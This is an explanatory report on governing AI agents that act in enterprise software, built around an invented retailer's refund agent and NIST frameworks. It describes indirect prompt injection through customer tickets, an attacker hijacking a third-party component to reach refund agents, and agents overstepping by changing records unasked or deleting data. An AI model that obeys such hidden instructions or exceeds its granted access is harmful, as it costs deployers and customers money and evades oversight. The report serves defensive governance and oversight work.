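# Governance and Control Requirements for AI Agents That Act in Enterprise Software

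## How AI agents act inside business software

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal someone has set, using software tools. Companies have begun to use agents in enterprise SaaS ("software as a service"), business software that a vendor runs and a company's staff use over the internet, such as systems for customer data, ticketing, email, payments and human resources. An agent with access to these systems can read a customer's history, but it can also change the customer's address, send a message in the company's name or pay out money. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations, has to answer for those actions. Much of the guidance on how to meet that responsibility comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards.

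Large companies have been the first to adopt AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisations were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Respondents judged for themselves what counts as "scaling", so the survey is better evidence of the trend than of the level of adoption. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 British businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found much lower use. In early 2025, 16 percent of businesses used any AI and 7 percent of those used agents, or about one business in ninety overall. That survey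 weighted its answers to match the real mix of business sizes, but it is now more than eighteen months old.

### One refund, step by step

Consider an invented retailer that has built an agent to handle refund requests. The agent works in a customer database, a ticketing tool and a payments tool, each from a different vendor. Its workload is the same every day:

| In an 8-hour day | Number | Average pace |
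|---|---|---|
| Tickets handled | 500 | about one a minute |
| Tool calls | 3,000 | six per ticket, or one every 10 seconds |
| Tool calls that change something | 1,000 | two per ticket, or one every 29 seconds |
| Refunds | 200 | one every 2.4 minutes |
| Refunds above $500 | 4 | one every two hours |

When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a $60 refund, the ticketing tool passes the message to the agent's software. The software sends the language model the company's standing instructions, the customer's message, and a list of the available tools with a description of each. The model then plans what to do, but it can only produce text, so it cannot reach the payments tool directly. Instead, it writes a request, in a fixed format, for the surrounding software to run a particular tool with particular values.

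A tool call is a request that an agent sends to another program to read or change something. Many agents now send tool calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI systems to other software. The announcement of the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample call only a few lines long, which gives the action (call a tool), the tool's name (search) and the search term (otters). A refund call has the same structure, with a payment number and an amount instead of a search term.

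The agent's software sends the call with an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder call a service for a limited time and purpose. The vendor's service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its scope (the kinds of access it grants) covers refunds. If the token passes, the service refunds $60 and updates the payment's record. This is a write action, a tool call that changes a record, sends a message, moves money or alters a permission.

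The result then goes back to the model, again as text. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a weather tool returns the temperature in New York as a line of plain text, with a separate marker for whether an error occurred. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop, in which the agent may fetch tools and data for the model several times before it returns an answer. In the lamp example, the agent might make four reads (the ticket, the customer's record, the payment, any earlier refunds) and two writes (the refund, and a reply that closes the ticket).

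The vendor's check establishes only that the token permits refunds, not that this customer is owed one, so a mistaken payment can also pass. The check also does not cover what led the model to request the payment. The model receives the customer's message as text alongside the company's own instructions, which leaves room for indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads.

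### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from ordinary automation

A chatbot could have reached the same conclusion about the lamp, but a person would have had to carry it out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that a model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the person then has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. Granados treats this as a waste of the person's time, which it often is. But the person who types in the refund is also a check, even if nobody planned it that way, and would probably stop at a suggestion to pay $6,000 for a $60 lamp. An agent acts on the model's output directly. At one write every 29 seconds, nobody at the retailer will read each one before it takes effect unless the company arranges for that.

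Booth and colleagues draw a similar boundary. Their proposed project covers systems that take in instructions, gather further information, potentially act on it and return a response. It excludes language models that answer only from their training and systems built solely to look up documents and answer from them.

Companies have let software change records without a person for decades. For example, an automated rule might refund a customer if the order cost less than $50 and the warehouse has scanned the return. A programmer wrote those steps in advance, an auditor can read them, and the rule does the same thing on every run. The retailer's agent, by contrast, is given a goal and a set of tools, and the model works out the steps as it goes. It may check the payment first on one ticket, and on another change a customer address that it judges to be wrong, even though nobody asked it to.

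Limits on AI agents are hard to set because agents' actions are hard to predict. Agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths to achieve their goals", according to *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agents and identity, and an agent with broad access may use tools or data that its owner did not expect. The post gives the deletion of entire datasets as an example of the damage. In the February draft, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

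Deployers partly decide where to draw the line between agents and automation, though. The retailer could let the model read the ticket and judge whether the lamp was broken, then have fixed code look up the price and pay exactly that amount. The model would still make a decision that costs money, but it could no longer choose the amount.

### Connectors, protocols and credentials

A connector is a ready-made link that carries requests from an AI system to one piece of business software and returns the results. MCP, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives connectors a common format, so an agent can find and use tools from many vendors in the same way. OAuth is a widely used standard by which a service issues access tokens that let a program act within set limits without holding anyone's password. A service account is an account in business software that belongs to a program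 instead of a person.

An MCP connection involves several parties. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists a user, a host (the application the user works in) and one or more clients, which make the connections. Each connection leads to a server, a program that offers a vendor's tools to the agent. The parties may belong to different organisations, so an agent's access to a payments tool can depend on several separate grants of trust.

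Under the July 2026 version, calls sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, a label on the outside of the message. A gateway, which is a checkpoint the deployer places between its agents and outside services, can therefore allow or block a tool without opening the message. The required labels give the action and the tool but not the amount, so they are the same for a $60 refund and a $6,000 refund. To treat large refunds differently, a gateway has to open the message.

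The other change is to how a call pauses. A server can answer a call with a request for more input, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then sends the call again with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol quotes a product head at the database company Supabase who wants to use this to have people confirm queries that would delete data.

Some agents use an API key instead of OAuth. An API key is a fixed string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login, and it is often the quickest way to get an agent running. NIST warns that an API key does not prove who is using it, works for anyone who obtains it, and gives broad access with no finer limits. At the retailer, an agent meant only to issue refunds could use its API key to do everything else the payments tool allows.

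### Three ways an agent gets into a company

The retailer built its own agent. It wrote the instructions, picked the model, chose the tools and holds the credentials, so it can change any of these and record every call. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's *Special Questions* (2026), a May survey of 313 Texas business executives, a professional services firm in the same position reports that it has developed and deployed an agent for customer support across its digital platform.

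Another route is a general assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, connected to the company's software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes MCP as the industry standard for such connections. The company still decides which connectors to allow and what access each one gets, but the assistant has no single job. One employee might ask it to summarise complaints and another to issue refunds for forty of them. It usually works with access that an employee has granted. The records may then show the assistant acting for that employee (delegation) or, if it uses the employee's own credentials, only the employee (impersonation).

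An embedded agent is one that a SaaS vendor supplies inside its own product. The payments vendor might add an agent that issues refunds, and the retailer would only have to switch it on. The vendor chooses the model, writes most of the instructions and runs the tool calls within its own systems, where the customer may see little beyond the changed record. A company can also acquire AI this way without quite deciding to. A laundry and personal services business told the Dallas Fed that it uses AI because AI is starting to arrive in its point-of-sale system. A lender wrote that much of the AI it uses comes through vendors, and that employees "are just beginning to realize that fact". Both comments are about AI in general rather than agents, but a company can acquire an embedded agent in the same way.

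It is hard to tell from the surveys which of these routes is most common. DSIT found that few British businesses developed AI in-house in early 2025, which would make most deployers customers. Coding agents may be changing that. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32 percent of respondents to the McKinsey survey said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with such tools. A large company may well have agents of all three kinds at once, and two of them may be able to refund the same purchase.

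### Frameworks, control catalogues and laws

The documents that bear on such a company do different jobs, and people often cite them as if they were interchangeable.

A risk framework describes the outcomes an organisation should seek and mostly leaves the means open. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary document from 2023, groups its outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One outcome is that the organisation can switch off an AI system whose results depart from its intended use, and that people know it is their job to do so. Each organisation decides how its off switch should work and how fast.

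A control is a specific safeguard that someone can check, such as a spending limit or a log, and a control catalogue is a list of controls to choose from. NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes one on the content of audit records. Each record must show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. An auditor could check a day's log of the refund agent's 3,000 tool calls against each item on that list. Nobody could test an outcome like "the organisation manages its risks" in the same way.

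The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires the companies it covers to protect personal data with security that fits the risk. That duty applies to the retailer's customer records whether an employee or an AI agent opens them.

The same document can be binding on some organisations and optional for others. US federal agencies must apply controls from Special Publication 800-53, but a private retailer may ignore it unless a contract with a customer requires otherwise. Organisations also have to make some decisions that none of these sources cover. The catalogue includes a control that requires two authorised people to approve a chosen action, but it does not set the refund amount at which their approval should be needed. If the retailer wants a person to review the four refunds a day above $500, it has to set that threshold itself.

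## Applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to an agent that acts

The retailer's $500 threshold is typical of the decisions that NIST leaves to each organisation. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has no pass mark and does not set how much risk an organisation may accept. Because the framework is voluntary, its "requirements" are only the things an organisation would have to achieve before it could honestly claim to follow the framework.

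The framework's four functions divide into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories (19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage). Each subcategory is a short statement in the present tense, such as "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". To apply one, a company can ask what evidence would convince a sceptical colleague that the statement is true of a particular agent.

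The Govern function covers the whole organisation's policies, responsibilities and attitude to risk. In Map, the organisation describes one AI system, its setting and what could go wrong. In Measure, it tests and monitors the system, and in Manage, it decides what to do about the risks and responds when something fails. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map. After that, it allows the functions to be carried out in any order, and an organisation with few resources may choose only some of the categories.

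The subcategories in this table matter most for an agent that can change records. NIST does not prescribe a form of evidence, so the last column lists evidence that would probably convince a careful reviewer at the retailer.

| Subcategory | Outcome, in short | Evidence for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6 | A working inventory of AI systems | An entry with the agent's owner, its model, its three tools and the date of the last check |
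| GOVERN 1.7 | Safe retirement of AI systems | A retirement procedure, and proof that earlier versions of the agent can no longer reach the payments tool |
| GOVERN 2.1 | Clear, documented roles and lines of communication | The name of the person who answers for the agent's refunds, which support staff also know |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Defined roles for people who work with AI or oversee it | A written rule on who approves refunds above $500 and what that person checks |
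| GOVERN 6.1, 6.2 | Policies for third-party risks, and fallback plans for high-risk third-party systems | Contract terms with the model's supplier and the three software vendors, and a plan for 500 tickets a day if one of them fails |
| MAP 3.5 | Human oversight that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented | Results of a trial in which reviewers faced some refunds that they ought to refuse |
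| MAP 4.1, 4.2 | Known risks and safeguards for every component, including bought ones | A parts list (model, connectors, tools) with the risks and safeguards for each part |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in live use | A record of each of the day's 3,000 tool calls, and alerts that reach a person |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Documented evaluation of security and resilience | Results from test tickets that contain hidden instructions |
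| MEASURE 2.8 | Documented examination of transparency and accountability risks | A sample of refunds that an auditor can trace to a ticket, an agent and a responsible person |
| MANAGE 2.4 | The means to override or switch off a misbehaving system, and people whose job it is | A dated drill that shows how long the agent kept writing after the order to stop |
| MANAGE 3.1 | Regular monitoring of third-party risks, with controls | A list of vendors' changes and the test that followed each one |
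| MANAGE 4.1 | A monitoring plan that includes user feedback, appeals, incidents, recovery and changes | A way for a customer whom the agent refused to reach a person who can reverse the decision |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Tracking of incidents and errors, and notice to the people they affect | An incident file that shows which customers the retailer told and when it corrected their accounts |

### Govern: responsibility for the agent

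GOVERN 1.6 calls for an inventory of "AI systems", and it isn't always obvious what counts as one. The refund agent clearly does, and so does any agent embedded in the payments tool. If the retailer builds its inventory only from its own engineers' projects, it will miss the embedded agents.

Retirement (GOVERN 1.7) is harder for an agent than for a chatbot. Taking a chatbot offline removes most of its risk, but a retired agent can leave live credentials behind, such as an API key that still gives access to the payments tool. NIST's wording, that retirement should not increase risks, covers a forgotten key well enough, but someone at the retailer has to remember that the key exists.

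The framework assigns responsibility to people. GOVERN 2.1 concerns the roles of "individuals and teams", and GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. So the retailer can't answer a complaint about a wrong refund by saying that the agent decided it.

GOVERN 3.2 takes more interpretation. It calls for policies on "human-AI configurations", NIST's term for how people and an AI system divide the work. NIST explains in an appendix that these can range from fully manual to fully autonomous, and that some systems, such as one that improves video compression, may need no human oversight. The refund agent falls at more than one point on that range. If a person approves the four refunds above $500, the agent makes the day's other 196 refunds on its own. A policy that classes the agent as "supervised" would be wrong about 98 percent of its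 refunds, so a policy for an agent has to specify the human's role in each action.

The refund agent also depends on at least four outside companies, so GOVERN 6 applies. NIST warns that a third party may supply opaque technology and may have a different risk tolerance from the deployer. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans only for third-party data or AI systems that an organisation deems high-risk, so the retailer must first decide which of its suppliers' data or systems are high-risk. The model probably qualifies, since a failure would leave 500 customers a day waiting for a reply.

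### Map: what the agent is for and what it could cost

NIST wrote some of the Map outcomes with a different kind of system in mind. Under MAP 2.1, the organisation defines the system's tasks and methods, and NIST gives classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples. The refund agent contains a generative model, but someone who read only that label would not learn that the agent moves money. Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents how people may use and oversee the system's output. At the retailer, the payments tool usually uses the output before any person sees it, and the documentation should record this.

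MAP 4 raises a similar question about which components belong to the AI system. The model and the connectors clearly do. The payments tool could be another component or just something the agent acts on, and the framework doesn't specify which. It makes sense to include it, because a mistake causes a loss when the tool makes the payment.

NIST defines the risk of a harmful event as a function of its likelihood and the size of the harm, and the retailer can estimate both roughly. Suppose one refund in a hundred is wrong and each wrong refund costs $60. At 200 refunds a day, the loss is $120 a day. A single refund of $6,000 for a $60 lamp would cost about as much as fifty such days. NIST asks the organisation to document the costs of expected errors (MAP 3.2) and how much risk it will tolerate (MAP 1.5). The retailer might reasonably accept the small, steady loss and insist on a safeguard against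 the large one. NIST leaves that choice to the retailer because it does not prescribe risk tolerance, though it does say that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

MAP 3.5 calls for oversight processes that are "defined, assessed, and documented", but companies may well skip the assessment. If a reviewer receives four requests a day and approves all 80 over twenty working days, the agent may be very good, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The approval record alone can't show which, but the organisation can find out by planting a few requests that should be refused. NIST says that how far people feel able to challenge an AI system's output needs further study, and suggests collecting data on how often and why they overrule it.

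### Measure: tests and live monitoring

MEASURE 2.7, which covers security, is dated. The common concerns NIST listed in 2023 were adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and the theft of models or data. Instructions hidden in a customer's ticket are arguably a kind of adversarial example, but a company working from this list could easily test for the wrong things.

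Newer NIST drafts are more useful on this point. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems that focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. A tester could use that index to check which attacks could reach the refund agent. A notice from the American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026), describes a second draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations. That suits the retailer because no standard test will contain its refund policy.

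It is encouraging if the refund agent ignores the hidden instructions in all the test tickets, but the retailer still needs to know how much money the agent could pay out if it obeyed one. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a NIST request for information on agent security, reports that respondents explicitly reject "the model will refuse" as a control.

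Under MEASURE 2.4, organizations monitor the system's "functionality and behavior" in production. A daily total of refunds and a record of every tool call are both forms of monitoring. The total would show a sudden jump in payments, but not that the agent had changed a customer's address without being asked.

On accountability (MEASURE 2.8), the framework's discussion of transparency is more helpful than the subcategory itself. NIST writes there that transparency extends to how and when people made decisions about a system and its use, "and by whom". If the agent works with an employee's credentials, the record names the employee even when the agent acted. An audit of the refund agent should therefore include some refunds where the auditor already knows who or what acted, to check whether the record is correct.

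The retailer cannot measure every risk, because it cannot test every sequence of steps the agent might choose. MEASURE 1.1 allows for this if the organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Following the framework therefore includes listing the untested situations, and a reviewer should be suspicious if there is no such list.

### Manage: whether to use the agent, and what happens when it fails

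The first decision under Manage is whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1). Under MANAGE 2.1, the organisation should also consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. For the retailer, an obvious alternative is a fixed rule that pays small refunds once the warehouse has scanned the return. If such a rule could handle half of the 200 daily refunds, the agent would handle only the other 100, and the retailer would have less to monitor.

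MANAGE 2.4 covers the ability to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use. A supervisor supersedes the agent's decision by reversing one refund, and might disengage the agent by sending its tickets to staff for the afternoon. Deactivating the agent ends its work. The retailer should be able to do all three, because a company that can only shut everything down may hesitate to do so.

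The refund agent makes 125 writes an hour, 25 of them refunds. NIST sets no time limit for stopping an agent, so a company that takes an hour to do so can still truthfully say that it has a mechanism and that people know their responsibilities. MEASURE 2.6 mentions response times among the safety metrics but gives no number.

MANAGE 3.1 applies to changes that third parties make. If the model's supplier releases a new version or a vendor alters a tool, the agent may behave differently even though the retailer hasn't changed its instructions. The retailer needs to learn of such changes in time to test them, which depends more on its contracts than on its software.

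The framework addresses customers in MANAGE 4.1, which includes "appeal and override" in its monitoring plan. MEASURE 3.3 also calls for a process for end users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. The agent can wrongly refuse a customer who is owed $60, an error companies tend to overlook because they think of a bad refund as money wrongly paid. That customer can't see the company's logs, and an appeal may be the only way the retailer learns of the error.

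When something goes wrong, MANAGE 4.3 asks the organisation to tell the relevant parties, including affected communities. It is less clear who should tell whom when the fault may lie with the model, a connector or the retailer's own instructions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that work is done, the retailer will have to set out these responsibilities in its contracts.

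### What the outcomes leave open

None of the 72 subcategories mentions an agent, a credential, a permission or a log. A second retailer could run the same refund agent on an API key shared with the company website, count refunds once a day, and stop the agent by emailing a contractor. It could list the agent in an inventory, document who emails the contractor, and record the daily count as monitoring. On a generous reading, it would then have evidence for every row of the table. The framework covers the right subjects, but following it would not have shown the retailer that these controls were weak.

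The gap is widest in four places:

- **Credentials.** NIST describes a secure system as one with protection against unauthorised access and use. It doesn't say whether an agent should have an identity of its own, or how long its access should last.
- **Action limits.** MAP 3.3 asks for a documented scope of application. A document that says "handles refunds" does not stop the agent from refunding $6,000 or editing an address.
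- **Delegation chains.** When an employee asks an assistant to issue a refund and the assistant passes the job to the refund agent, someone should be able to reconstruct who authorised what. GOVERN 2.1 covers lines of communication between people, and no subcategory covers authority that passes from one piece of software to another.
- **Action-level logs.** MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring, but the framework doesn't specify what a record of a single action should contain.

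For these details a deployer has to turn to control catalogues and to the overlays that adapt them to agents.

### What the 2024 profile adds

NIST added some of the missing detail in July 2024 with the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or use. *NIST: Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)*, a summary from an organisation that gave NIST input on the document, describes 12 key risks and more than 200 actions, which correspond to parts of the AI RMF. A company that finds MEASURE 2.7 too vague can look up the suggestions for that subcategory in the profile.

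Several of the twelve risks matter to the refund agent. One is confabulation, where a model confidently states something false, such as a returns policy that doesn't exist. Another is information security, which in the profile includes direct and indirect prompt injection. A third is risk from the supply chain behind a model, and a fourth is that people misjudge AI systems or rely on them too much.

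The profile deals mainly with what a model generates, and none of its twelve risks is an agent acting without authority. Suppose an agent misjudges an honest complaint and uses a valid token to pay out ten times the price. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent may not have written anything false. This is one of the most ordinary ways for a deployer to lose money, but the profile's categories fit it badly.

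### The dispute over whether agents need their own framework

The text of the AI RMF gives good support to the view that it already covers agents. NIST set out to make the framework "universally applicable to any AI technology". It defines an AI system as one that can, with varying levels of autonomy, "generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, and a refund is such a decision. NIST also recognises that risks can come from a system's interactions with other AI systems. The framework's lack of detail has kept it usable. The Model Context Protocol did not exist when NIST published the framework in January 2023, yet the need for an inventory and an off switch applies to agents that use the protocol. A detailed rule written then about connecting models to software would probably be useless by now.

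Some security specialists support the opposing view. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Participants ranked a risk management framework for agentic AI tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness among areas of work in AI security. According to the paper, existing security measures and governance frameworks "may no longer suffice" as AI systems become more autonomous.

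Some of the paper's authors have a stake in that conclusion. One co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on agents, including the new framework, could enlarge that company's market. The research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for such influence, and the rankings came from the participants rather than the authors. The disclosure is a reason to treat the result with care, but not to dismiss it.

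The brief description of the proposed framework is more of a problem for its supporters, because the AI RMF already covers most of what it would provide, which is governance across an agent's lifecycle, continuous monitoring, and ways to assess and contain risks. The participants ranked permission frameworks higher, third in importance. These would manage and audit what agents do in outside systems, with fine-grained permissions that an organisation can govern by policy. None of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories provides for this. The rankings reported by Gekker and colleagues are therefore better evidence that the AI RMF lacks detail about permissions than that it should be replaced.

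According to the Technology Policy Institute, respondents to NIST agreed that the agency's digital identity guidelines, Special Publication 800-63, are also the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

NIST's 2023 definition was about outputs, but NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines agents as systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". Someone can read an output before it is used, but an action has already happened by the time anyone reviews it. Most of what the AI RMF leaves open follows from this difference.

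The two sides are closer than they sound, because the framework itself provides for profiles. NIST mentions large language models, cloud services and acquisition as possible subjects for one, and it prescribes no template. It also suggests that an organisation compare a Current Profile, which describes what it does now, with a Target Profile, which describes what it wants to achieve. The retailer can write both for its agent without waiting for anyone. Part of the result might look like this:

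| Subcategory | Current Profile | Target Profile |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Staff review large refunds when they have time | A named reviewer approves every refund above $500 before payment |
| MEASURE 2.4 | A daily total of refunds | A record of every tool call, with the ticket and any amount |
| MANAGE 2.4 | One engineer can stop the agent within an hour (125 writes) | Any shift supervisor can stop it within a minute (about two writes) |

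The retailer had to supply every number in the right-hand column. The best argument for a shared agent profile is that it would spare thousands of companies from doing this alone and give auditors something to compare them against. The text gives much less support to the claim that the AI RMF ignores agents altogether.

### The draft successor

NIST (2026) announced on 9 December that it had released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST uses in its late 2026 documents in place of "AI". The graphic accompanying the announcement shows the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so companies that have organised their work under them should not need a new structure. The version number still suggests substantial changes, since NIST's policy is to change the first digit only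 for major revisions.

Because a draft can change before it becomes final, version 1.0 is the one to cite in a contract or an audit for now. The comment deadline of 18 December 2026 in NIST's November bulletin applies to a separate draft, the taxonomy of attacks.

One part of the revision has been public for longer. A notice above the online text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) says that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This could affect the governance of refund agents because GOVERN 3.2, on the roles of people who oversee AI, is in a category whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST deletes or rewrites that category, GOVERN 3.2 may move or get a new number. A company that records the full wording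 of each outcome along with its number will find the change easier to follow.

### Claims of alignment

Vendors have begun to publish documents that compare their agent products with the AI RMF. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) assesses the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling agents, against "all 19 subcategories" of the framework. It rates 12 as fully addressed, 7 as partially addressed and none as missing.

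The framework has 19 categories and 72 subcategories, so Microsoft has scored the toolkit by category, not by subcategory as it says. A single mark for a category can hide a gap in one of its subcategories. GOVERN 1, for example, has seven subcategories, including ones on keeping an inventory of AI systems and retiring them safely. Microsoft marks the category as fully addressed. As evidence, it lists many software components that enforce policies, along with policy templates, but no inventory and no procedure for retiring systems.

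Some of Microsoft's headings don't match the framework's either. Microsoft's GOVERN 4 covers practices with third parties, which NIST covers in GOVERN 6. NIST's GOVERN 4 is about a culture that considers and communicates risk. Under GOVERN 6, Microsoft lists its comparisons with seven other frameworks and laws, and includes nothing about what happens when a vendor's AI system fails, which is the subject of NIST's GOVERN 6.2.

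A more serious problem is that software can't achieve many of the outcomes, because they describe an organisation. For GOVERN 2, on accountability, Microsoft cites tamper-evident records and four access roles (reader, writer, administrator and auditor). These are useful features, but NIST asks for documented responsibilities, trained staff and executives who take responsibility for risk decisions. A retailer that installs the toolkit still has to arrange all of these itself. For GOVERN 3, Microsoft cites the code of conduct and contribution guide of its own open-source project and doesn't address the subcategory on human oversight, though it acknowledges that this category is mainly a matter for organisations.

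Microsoft calls the document an internal self-assessment, not a certification, and tells organisations to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors. The toolkit may well help with several outcomes, since it includes kill switches, audit records and a gateway for MCP traffic. The risk is that a buyer copies the score into its own compliance file. A buyer can check a vendor's score or similar claim fairly quickly by asking for evidence on GOVERN 1.6, GOVERN 3.2 and MANAGE 2.4, using NIST's full wording, and then asking which parts of each outcome the buyer's own staff would still have to do.

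## Choosing agent-specific guidance and finding which rules bind

NIST has not yet published a set of security controls for AI agents, so a company that wants its agent to issue refunds this winter has to rely on other documents, nearly all of them voluntary. It also has to find out which laws apply, because several do even though they don't mention agents.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

A control overlay is a selection of controls from a general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The catalogue here is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as Special Publication 800-53. NIST considers both how strong a control's protection is and how much confidence an organisation can have in it. For example, a spending limit at the retailer would have to block a $6,000 refund, and the retailer would also need evidence, such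 as a test, that it does.

In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for a series of AI overlays that would cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers (NIST, 2025). The trade outlet ExecutiveGov gives the example of an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries. The refund agent would come under the single-agent overlay. If employees' assistants could pass refunds to it, the retailer would probably need the multi-agent overlay.

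As of early December 2026, NIST has not released even a public draft of either agent overlay. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has a document for only one of the five cases, an outline on predictive AI from January. In October, an executive order on the term "super intelligence" led NIST to rename the project from COSAiS to COSIS. An agent cannot yet be "COSAiS-compliant", even if its vendor advertises it that way.

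In the meantime, a deployer can write its own overlay. For example, the catalogue includes a control on managing changes to a system's configuration. For the refund agent, the retailer could specify that a "change" includes a new model version, an edit to the standing instructions and a vendor's new description of a tool. The overlay can be small because the retailer can assume that its ordinary security controls are already in place. According to DHInsights, NIST's overlays will be written on the same assumption.

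NIST's Cyber AI Profile is further along. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is separate from the AI RMF, and many companies already organise their security work around it. The draft, IR 8596, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attacks that use AI. The refund agent belongs under the security of AI systems, for which the draft's examples include customer service (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*).

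Comments on that preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft during the year. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile could help a security team fit an agent into its existing programme. But it follows the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes, so it leaves the same kind of decisions to the deployer as the AI RMF does.

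The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of work, so a deployer cannot comply with it. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) lists the initiative's three parts as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the agency's role in the first part as producing "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization". The retailer might follow this work to see what its vendors will support in a year or two.

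### Guidance a deployer can use now

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have published the most practical guidance so far. The official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) also released on 1 May. The guidance groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

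One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the retailer's case. A company's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its access, and the agent's permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can then use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Deployers should therefore review every added component and check permission for each request.

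The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices and list which ones matter most to developers, vendors and operators. The retailer built its own agent, so it is both developer and operator and needs all the lists. A company that switches on an embedded agent is only an operator. It can't give the agent its own cryptographic keys or restrict its tools from inside, but it can ask the vendor about those recommendations. This is probably the best use of the document for smaller companies, because some practices, such as training agents in simulated environments, are far beyond them.

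The hardest recommendation to follow is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, it rules out the refund agent, which moves money and reads customer records. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never used for them. A more workable reading is that a company should start with low-risk tasks and use limits to keep them low-risk. A $60 refund that staff can reverse is a modest risk if the agent cannot pay $6,000, though the agencies don't set an amount. A refund limit doesn't protect customer records, so the retailer would also have to restrict which records the agent can open.

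Singapore's guidance is more useful for deciding the order of work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, begins with assessing and limiting risks before deployment, then covers human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of the people who use the agent. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework's audience as organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Most other guidance covers buyers less.

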